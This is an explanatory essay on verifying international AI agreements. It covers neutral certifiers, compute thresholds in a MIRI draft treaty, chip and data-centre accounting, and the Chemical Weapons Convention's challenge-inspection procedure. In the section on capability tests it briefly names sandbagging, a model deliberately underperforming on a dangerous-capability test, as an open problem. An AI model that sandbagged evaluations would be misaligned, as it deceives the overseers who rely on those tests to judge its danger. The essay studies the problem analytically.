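# Managed access and neutral certifiers: confirming a state's claims without exposing its secrets

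## Why a threatened state might turn to a neutral certifier

Managed access is a form of arms inspection in which a state may hide secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question, as long as it still helps them answer it. A neutral certifier is a third party that examines the evidence and tells the other side only an agreed conclusion, such as whether a program is within a treaty limit. Both ideas come from chemical and nuclear arms control. They have drawn new interest because the United States and China are competing to build very capable AI systems, and some strategists think one country might attack the other's program rather than let it win.

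In a hypothetical case, State A runs a large AI program across a dozen data centres. It has agreed with its rival, State B, to limit the training of very powerful AI models, and it is keeping to that limit. B cannot see that A is complying. B's satellites show new buildings and power lines, its spies report large purchases of chips, and some of its generals are sure that A is cheating. If B's leaders come to agree with the generals, B may strike. A could try to end the suspicion by giving visitors full access to its data centres, but these also run some of A's military software and hold its companies' trade secrets, and any visitor would learn where the power comes in and who works there.

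A is the inspected state, whose secrets are at risk. B is the audience state, the rival that needs reassurance and might otherwise attack. The neutral certifier is the intermediary between them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that in a real treaty each rival would often play both roles, proving its own good conduct while checking the other's.

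Three international bodies have done parts of the certifier's job. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the temporary United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

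### Why anyone would attack an AI program

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Karl Mueller lists the forms such an attack could take against AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The targets could be chip factories, data centres, power stations, AI models or the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, covert sabotage or assassination. States have used or considered nearly all of these against rivals' nuclear programs.

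The best-known argument that such attacks are likely comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons fast enough to escape nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use them. So the rivals would disable the project before it got that far, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Each state, knowing this, would hesitate to race ahead. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, though it relies on the threat of attacking first rather than of retaliating.

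The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a state disarm a nuclear power that had hidden and dispersed its forces well. If he is right, B has much less to fear than it thinks. But Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so B might strike even if the danger isn't real.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges American officials to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching human-level AI. Data centres have already been attacked in an ordinary war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

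The main objection to mutual assured AI malfunction is that it requires each side to know how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither side can know this reliably. Chips and data centres are visible from outside, but they are a poor guide to progress because better algorithms can make up for less hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold warns that B might see A stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. B might also miss a real breakthrough. Since missing one could be fatal and progress could be very quick, B has a reason to act on weak evidence.

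Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts their framework. They added that the threat of sabotage gives states a motive to build inspection systems they would otherwise neglect. That may well be true, but it concedes Arnold's factual point. On either account, B cannot tell whether a program is keeping the rules, so it could bomb one that is. A certifier might be able to tell B, but only if the two states have agreed on what counts as a violation. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the proposed red lines as both unclear and impossible to monitor, and an inspector can help only with the monitoring.

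Washington and Beijing currently have no such certifier. The AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026 has no means of verification, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

### Why A cannot simply let B look

States seldom let a rival's inspectors in, though this is the obvious remedy for ignorance like B's. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), this is because access that would reveal cheating also tends to reveal weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and set it out in a mathematical model of two rivals who bargain over many rounds.

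In each round the state that might arm (A, in the invented case) can pay a cost *k* to try for a forbidden capability. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and success is plain for all to see. If the attempt fails, B detects it with probability *τ*, which rises as A opens itself to monitoring. A's cheating therefore comes to light in any one round with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). With a one-in-ten chance of success and a one-in-two chance of detection, that makes 55 per cent. A will keep the deal if

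*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is also the most B can offer A as a reward for compliance. *G* is what A would gain from having the new capability, compared with getting caught and punished. *δ* is slightly less than one because both states value the future a little less than the present. The left side is what A risks by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. With everything else fixed, the inequality sets a minimum for *τ*. Below that level of monitoring, A does better by cheating, so B has no reason to trust the deal.

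There is also a ceiling. The more B's inspectors see, the better B would do in a war with A. Past some degree of openness B would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than keep the agreement. A foresees this and refuses to open that far. An agreement with inspections is possible only where the floor lies below the ceiling. (In the paper itself the letters are the other way round: A monitors and B might arm.)

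One surprising result is that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always find a level of monitoring that suited both, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring would never have to be perfect. The obstacle to a deal is therefore the unrelated information that inspections reveal while checking compliance. A method that reveals less of it can make a deal possible even if the states trust each other no more than before.

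The model leaves out false alarms, which matter for AI and are half of Arnold's worry. In it, B sometimes misses cheating but never detects cheating that didn't happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, since an honest state might be punished anyway.

The historical evidence for the trade-off is good. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because the Admiralty did not want other countries to learn that some stocks of war material were dangerously low. Iraq is a starker example, because it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, so opening the office to inspectors would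 have shown a hostile power how to reach him. American officials mostly read the obstruction as a sign of guilt. For Iraq, Coe and Vaynman rely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who drew on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. Their account of why Iraq blocked the inspectors is persuasive, but no recording could establish their further claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off.

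Narrower inspections can also ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 allowed much narrower access. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted this arrangement even though it could have missed some cheating.

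Whether AI allows anything similar is disputed. The trade-off is worst where the forbidden activity looks like ordinary civilian work and takes place alongside other secrets, and AI closely fits that description. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that the IAEA learns little about a country's army by visiting a nuclear power plant, whereas checking a large AI model would probably require access to its algorithms and training data. They conclude that an "IAEA for AI" is a fundamentally flawed idea.

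Harack and colleagues agree that the trade-off is the central political problem for some AI agreements, but they are more hopeful about solving it. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that about five years of serious effort would probably change this. The two camps differ over whether a check must disclose what it examines. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points to methods by which one party runs an agreed test on its own private data and the other sees only the result, with proof that the right test ran on the right data. Engineers can write the program to keep nothing except the answer, whereas a human inspector remembers what they saw. Harack also warns against betting that today's commercial versions would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them, so for those two states the optimistic case still depends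 on equipment that nobody has built.

### Four ways to reassure a rival

State A has four broad choices, and each exposes something different.

| What A does | What B learns | What A exposes | The main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays silent | Whatever its own satellites and spies pick up | Nothing new | B may take missing evidence as a sign of good hiding |
| Publishes openly | Whatever A chooses to release | The published facts and anything experts can infer from them, to the whole world | B cannot tell what A left out |
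| Admits B's inspectors | Whatever the inspectors see | Sites, staff, defences and unrelated work, to the likeliest attacker | The visit can help B plan a strike |
| Uses a neutral certifier | An agreed conclusion | The evidence, to the certifier alone | Both states must trust the certifier |

States have sometimes been able to keep to a limit without having to prove it. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and rivals could count them by ordinary spying. A data centre is just as hard to hide, but the limit in the invented case concerns what its computers are doing, which cannot be seen from above. A state that offers no proof can also be suspected when it is innocent. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, with almost no direct evidence, that Iraq was still seeking forbidden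 weapons. They did not find the lack of evidence strange, because Iraq had a record of skilful concealment.

Publication suits facts that A is happy for anyone to know, such as its safety rules or the general purpose of a site. It works badly for negative claims, because documents about permitted training runs cannot show that A did no forbidden ones. A rival's analysts may also use harmless-looking figures to work out something A did not mean to reveal. Direct inspection is a much better way to check a negative claim, since B chooses what to examine and trusts its own inspectors. But some of those inspectors may be spies sent to recruit informants or collect targeting intelligence, which is information that helps an attacker find, choose or harm a site or person.

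A neutral certifier is meant to gather the evidence an inspector would, without sharing the inspector's loyalties. Coe and Vaynman write that in principle this removes the trade-off altogether, because the certifier sees enough to judge and B receives only the judgement. In practice, B has to trust the certifier to report any violation it finds, even under pressure from A. The certifier must also convince A that it will disclose nothing else and that B has not planted anyone on its staff. Iraq had grounds to fear such infiltration, since the CIA penetrated inspection teams there and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

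## Turning "this program is no threat" into a claim that can be checked

No neutral certifier could vouch for the claim that State A's AI program is no threat to State B, even though this is what B would most like to hear. The claim combines A's intentions, capabilities and future conduct, and evidence about one of these settles little about the others. A's leaders may not intend to attack anyone but still have a model that could help them do it. They may also change their minds or lose office soon after the inspection.

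*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that replaces claims about intention, capability and future conduct with things an inspector can observe. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Inspectors don't have to establish a developer's intention, because any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the treaty limits the computing that goes into it. For future conduct, the treaty relies on continuous monitoring rather than a promise.

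Arms controllers have replaced a vague aim with a measurable limit before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to hinder the development of bigger warheads. They agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to argue about what counted as big.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum, also turns governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" before discussing how to check them. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that the tools vary in maturity. Settling the claims early is useful because some tools can check several rules but others fit only one. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering firm building some of the equipment, asks governments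 and companies which claims they want most.

### Five things a claim has to specify

A usable claim specifies its object, a threshold, a period, the places it covers and the evidence that would refute it. State A might offer this one: "From January to March, nobody used the AI chips at our twelve declared data centres to train a model with more than 10^24 operations." (An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.)

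The claim here is about a training run, so "training" needs a definition. The MIRI draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. If it counted only the first stage of building a model, A could stop just under the limit and go on improving the model under another name. To measure a run against the threshold, the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Chips can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, and this rule prevents a developer from lowering the total by switching formats.

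A certificate for January to March doesn't cover anything that happens in April. If A starts a run in March and finishes it in April, the run might stay below 10^24 operations in each quarter but reach that number in total, so the certifier has to count each run from its beginning. A's claim covers only the twelve data centres it declared.

The two states also have to agree in advance on what would prove the claim false. A training log showing more than 10^24 operations would disprove it. Missing logs are harder to judge, and unless the states have already decided whether unexplained computing time is a violation or an open question, they will argue about it when a gap is found. A's own declaration cannot serve as the evidence, because self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

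Narrow wording also protects A. Once the parties have agreed on a short list of claims, as Amodo proposes, A can withhold its models' parameters, its customers' data and anything about its buildings that the claims do not cover.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Its main rules are these:

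| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve, using only listed techniques |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
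| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

The separate limit on further training exists because of models already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not recall those published models, but it could stop people from improving them much.

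Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and other proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. A certifier can tell B whether A stayed under the agreed ceiling, but inspecting A's data centres can't show whether that ceiling is low enough to keep B safe.

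### From operations to chips and days

Inspectors can count chips and days more easily than operations, so it helps to convert the limit. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. Suppose that in a real training run it manages about 40 per cent of this, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then the banned amount of training takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds

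There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this comes to about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and 10,000 chips would need just under three.

The result depends on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and chips running at half their maximum speed, which gives about 10^15 operations a second and cuts the run to roughly 12,000 chip-days. At that speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take two years to reach the banned amount of computation, compared with five years at the slower speed. A certifier should use the fastest plausible speed, because an inspector who overestimates how long a forbidden run takes may overlook one.

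A large program would have to account for nearly all of its chips' time. Suppose A's dozen data centres hold 10,000 chips each. Working together, they could finish a forbidden run in under six hours, even at the slower speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre might show that it had not contributed to such a run. It would keep a register of what its chips did, let the other side test the register, and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. Over 90 days A's chips would supply 10.8 million chip-days, so the unexplained remainder would have to stay below 0.3 per cent. A could ask for a larger allowance if the spare hours were scattered across sites that could not have worked together, but advances in distributed training, which splits one run among several data centres, are weakening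 that argument.

### What a compute limit leaves out

Better algorithms can make up for less hardware, so a fixed limit on computing gets looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical efficiency gain of about threefold a year. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the draft's limit. At the historical rate, a developer could build an equally capable model within the limit a year later. In a little over four years, a developer could stay within the limit and match a model that had once needed 10^26 operations. To hold capability steady, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit to about 10^23 after two years and keep cutting.

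Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the operations needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. A could therefore earn a truthful certificate every year while B had less and less reason to be reassured by it.

The draft has two remedies. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits at short notice, and a separate article would ban research that makes training much more efficient. But compliance with the ban would be harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, were developed on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail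 in large ones, so researchers working in secret would still need bigger clusters to learn which of their ideas work at scale. That need would probably slow them down, but it is a weak basis for certifying that the research has stopped.

The limit also doesn't cover what A does with the models it already has. Newer models can do better on hard problems by computing for longer before they answer, and this computation doesn't count as training.

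### Approved models, civilian clusters and failed tests

The claim "only approved models run on our declared chips" fills part of that gap. Scher includes this restriction in a catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms, and Amodo offers a similar claim, that the model running on a given set of chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests. A model is a set of files, so an inspector can in principle compare the running version with the approved one. But the certificate would still be true if an approved model wrote malware or helped to design its successor. Scher and colleagues think it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. Most of the difficulty lies in approving the model, because whoever does so has to judge whether it is dangerous, while the certifier only confirms that the running model is the approved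 one.

"Our declared civilian clusters do no military work" sounds more reassuring than either of those claims, but as worded it is the worst of the candidates. Nothing in a computation makes it military, since the same program can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and the chips perform the same arithmetic for both. Harack and colleagues note that without declarations it is very difficult to tell types of computing work apart, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A could make a narrower claim, for example that no defence agency holds an account at these sites and no defence contract pays for work there. A certifier could check that against customer records, but would miss a defence agency that used a front company.

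Even a true claim of this sort would not cover the military's own clusters, which probably worry B most, and A could still train a model at a civilian site and copy it to a military one. In the invented case, A could not make the claim until it had moved its military software out of these data centres.

The last candidate is "this model failed a dangerous-capability test". A test might ask whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, so failure is the good result. This claim comes closest to what B cares about, since it concerns what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. But although success proves that a model has an ability, failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. More training or better tools might also bring the ability out later. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, among the open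 problems.

Scher and Thiergart separate three difficulties: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe during the test, and having a test that works. Engineers might solve the first two without solving the third. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work still describes evaluating the most advanced models as a difficult problem. There is also a political difficulty, because a test that one government wrote alone is unlikely to reassure the other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing for Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that the classification of a leading American model as dangerous rested mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. A defensible certificate would cover only the tested model, not A's other models, and would identify its exact version, the jointly agreed test, the score, the date, and the tools and time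 the testers had.

### Why "nothing is hidden elsewhere" needs so much more evidence

Every claim so far concerns chips or models that A has declared. B will also want to know that there are no others, which is much harder to prove. A can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues point out, and the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. But to prove that it has no secret data centre, A would have to account for every place where one could be. Before 1991, Iraq ran an undeclared nuclear program while the IAEA was finding its declared material in order.

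According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers cope with this in three ways. They build the system around declarations, which are limited in number and make definite statements that can turn out to be wrong. They search separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also track an essential ingredient that is finite, such as AI chips. The more of the world's AI chips the inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden program must be.

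The accounting of chips has made real progress but is still far too incomplete for a strict limit. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A thousand H100s, equal to 0.1% of that number, could break a limit of 10^24 operations in a month.

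Searching for the buildings leaves a similar gap, because smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for its building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one open-source study of satellite images, a computer program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A single study with four small sites is weak evidence for where the detection limit lies, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But they would be searching a state that was actively hiding its sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

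The choice of limit therefore affects how much anyone can say about hidden sites. At the slower speed used above, a run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, and a site of that size is hard to conceal. A run of 10^24 operations fits in a building that satellites may not be able to pick out. A stricter limit rules out a larger number of dangerous models, but the certifier must then exclude much smaller hiding places, and limits tend to need tightening as algorithms improve.

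Tracking chips from the factory would help, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be more reliable than hunting for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. If inspectors could follow every new chip to a declared site, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began. Harack and colleagues caution that a state might make chips in secret, although the money and skilled people it had already committed to known factories would limit how many.

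A certifier could still make a negative claim if it specified its own threshold. For example, it could say, "We searched these regions and found no undeclared site drawing more than 10 megawatts." An inspectorate could defend that statement, and B could refute it by finding such a site. B would have to decide for itself how much to worry about smaller sites.

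## Negotiating access to a sensitive site under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Once two states have agreed on the wording of a claim, someone has to enter the sites it covers, and these often hold unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for doing this. Its negotiators faced much the same problem as State A does with its data centres. Equipment that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve agents, and the company that owns it wants to keep its processes from competitors. A military base with no chemical weapons may still hold many other secrets.

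OPCW inspectors make routine visits to plants that member states have declared. A challenge inspection can take place anywhere on a member's territory, declared or not, at the request of any other member, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Article IX of the treaty creates this power, and Part X of the Verification Annex, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. No state has ever used this power, so the evidence on how it would work comes from the treaty's wording, practice runs and specialists' opinions.

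### From the request to the site boundary

The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments. It has to name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It can hold back the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The treaty sets no standard of proof, so a "concern" is enough, and the state need not reveal its sources, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which records a Washington workshop where 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection.

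The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The two states in dispute cannot vote, and because the threshold counts all members, every absence or abstention makes the inspection harder to stop. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, describes this "red light" procedure in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) and concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. If the Council had to vote in favour of each inspection, the accused state's allies could block one far more easily.

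At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the OPCW tells the inspected state which site they want to see. The other deadlines run from their arrival at the point of entry:

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspected state has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It has accepted the boundary drawn by the requesting state or proposed another |
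| 36 | It has brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they start watching the exits |
| 108 | It has let them inside |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, after at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

These are maximum times, and a state that wants to look cooperative can move faster. Sites already declared under the treaty have a shorter timetable. Inspectors must reach them within 24 hours, and for most of these sites the briefing and discussion before entry may take no more than three hours.

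Much of the waiting time is set aside for negotiating the boundary. The inspected state may propose its own, which must contain all of the requested one and should run close to it. Tucker's experts saw two motives for proposing a wider boundary. It keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, and it gives a cheat more places to put things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's boundary becomes final. The state gains no extra time by holding out, because the inspectors must be inside the requested boundary by hour 108.

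### Why delay alone should not allow removal

Including the 12 hours' notice, the inspected state has up to 120 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors in. It might need those five days to find out who owns the site, get a decent map and put unrelated secrets away, but it could also use them to remove evidence of a violation.

The treaty protects against this through exit monitoring. The inspected state begins by logging traffic or filming the exits, and hands over the records when the inspectors arrive. The inspectors then take over the monitoring from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. They photograph the traffic and may search departing vehicles. If the inspected state limits a search, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected breach.

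The arrangement has gaps. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered a suspect's monitoring of its own exits "utterly lacking in credibility". If the inspected state uses all its allotted time, 48 hours can pass between the notice and the inspectors' first look at the gates. The inspectors are also not allowed to search people or personal cars leaving the site. In a trial at a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift, and dozens of vehicles drove off at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums, so anybody could have left with a box of documents in the boot of a car.

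Chemical traces make up for some of this. While they wait, the inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water along the boundary, and it is hard to make chemical weapons without releasing something detectable. Asada also cites arms control experts who think that traces would survive in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. If they are right, the five-day delay matters less than whether the inspectors eventually reach the vessel. An AI program may leave no such residue. An operator could delete a training log in seconds and send a copy of a model off-site over a cable. State B could therefore accept a five-day delay only if State A was already unable to alter its records.

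A recent case in Syria shows how evidence can be lost when nobody monitors a site's exits. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from Bashar al-Assad's former government told OPCW staff about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The new government, which has cooperated with the OPCW, agreed to a visit, but the two sides postponed it because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW advised the Syrians to leave the cylinders in place. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Syrian officials explained the next day that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard. The inspectors went there and saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders. The removal could have been an innocent mistake, and Syria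 has promised to investigate it, but the inspectors lost their chance to examine the cylinders intact.

### What the inspected state may hide, and what it owes in return

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and their hosts negotiate how much access to give to each place. This is managed access, and Part X lists measures the inspected state may use to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may:

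- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put covers over displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the products these break down into;
- ask the inspectors to choose only some of the buildings or rooms;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

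Some of these measures barely limit what inspectors can check. A cover over a radar set hides its design but still lets them see that it isn't a chemical reactor. The restriction on samples limits them more. It keeps a company's formulas out of the laboratory report, and software can enforce it by showing the chemist only part of the result, but it would also conceal a new type of poison that is not on the lists. Tucker's experts thought that samples suspected of containing one would have to go to an outside laboratory. They also thought it would be sensible to send a single inspector into a pilot plant, where a company tries out new processes. That inspector would walk through to confirm that there were no weapons inside while the others waited at the door.

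If the inspected state gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means. It might lift part of a cover, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. A navy that refuses to let anyone walk through a sonar laboratory, for example, could open the door long enough to show that the room has no chemical pipework, and offer a sample from the drain. If the navy refuses entry and offers no alternative, the state has broken the treaty, even if the laboratory contains only sonar equipment.

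Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they think will work, avoid gathering clearly irrelevant facts, and discard any irrelevant material they collect by mistake. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated confidential information, but the OPCW decides whether to agree.

The duty to offer alternatives only requires a state to try, so an honest state can fulfil it and still leave the inspectors in doubt. The treaty also requires "the greatest degree of access" but takes account of constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, inspectors may need a warrant if the owner of a site refuses them entry, while Japan relies on fining owners who refuse. The treaty forbids states to use these exceptions to conceal a breach, but Asada doubts that the ban would work in practice. It is certainly hard to apply,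 since somebody would have to see what was being withheld to know whether the excuse was genuine. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse any challenge inspection that might threaten national security, and Asada concludes that the United States would break the treaty if a president did so.

The duty has some force because the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. A state can keep a room closed, but other governments will find out.

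### How much a random selection can prove

Choosing some buildings at random, known as random selective access, is attractive to a state with many secrets because most of its buildings stay shut. How much the inspectors learn depends on the numbers. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and two of them contain something forbidden. If the inspectors choose *n* buildings, the probability that they miss both is

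(40 − *n*)(39 − *n*) ÷ (40 × 39)

If inspectors open 10 of the 40 buildings, their chance of missing both is (30 × 29) ÷ 1,560, or about 56 per cent, so they have a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 20 buildings the chance of finding at least one rises to 76 per cent. To reach 90 per cent they would have to open 27, leaving the inspected state with only 13 closed.

The method works much better against a violation spread across many buildings. If 10 of the 40 buildings were forbidden, inspectors who chose 10 at random would find at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. If only one was forbidden, the chance of finding it would be 25 per cent.

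A clean result should therefore reassure B only a little. Suppose B thinks the site is equally likely to have two forbidden buildings or none. If inspectors find nothing in 10 buildings, B should still put the chance of a violation at about 36 per cent, and after 20 at about 20 per cent. Deterrence is easier to achieve than reassurance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk, and a 44 per cent chance of getting caught may be enough.

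These figures assume that nobody moves anything once the choice of buildings is known and that inspectors recognise a forbidden building when they enter one. They also assume that inspectors have no idea where to look, which may be too pessimistic. Under Part X, inspectors select buildings "of their choice", so despite the method's name they can act on a tip or a suspicious detail.

Tucker's workshop gave the experts a scenario in which the method went wrong. The hosts offered the inspectors access to five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, picked by room number. If one room was forbidden, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of finding it. The five rooms were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a hallway and asked to see it. The escorts refused because it was not among the chosen rooms. Some of the experts thought the inspectors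 should never have accepted this arrangement. The method works best for buildings that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. For the laboratory, several experts preferred an informed choice, in which the inspectors would walk through the whole building with the doors open and then pick five rooms to examine closely.

### The requesting state's observer

The inspectors are supposed to be neutral, and nobody from the requesting or the inspected state may serve on the team. But the requesting state may send an observer to represent its interests. Under Part X, the observer may stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the inspectors, who must keep the observer informed about what they find. In the invented case, this would give B a running account of a visit to A's most sensitive sites. The observer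 does not have the same duty as the inspectors to protect confidential information.

In one British mock inspection, the person playing the observer had instructions to collect intelligence and a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information. Tucker's experts took this as a warning against heavy-handed treatment, because an angry observer can discredit a sound inspection. The incident is at least as good a reason to guard against observers who come to collect intelligence.

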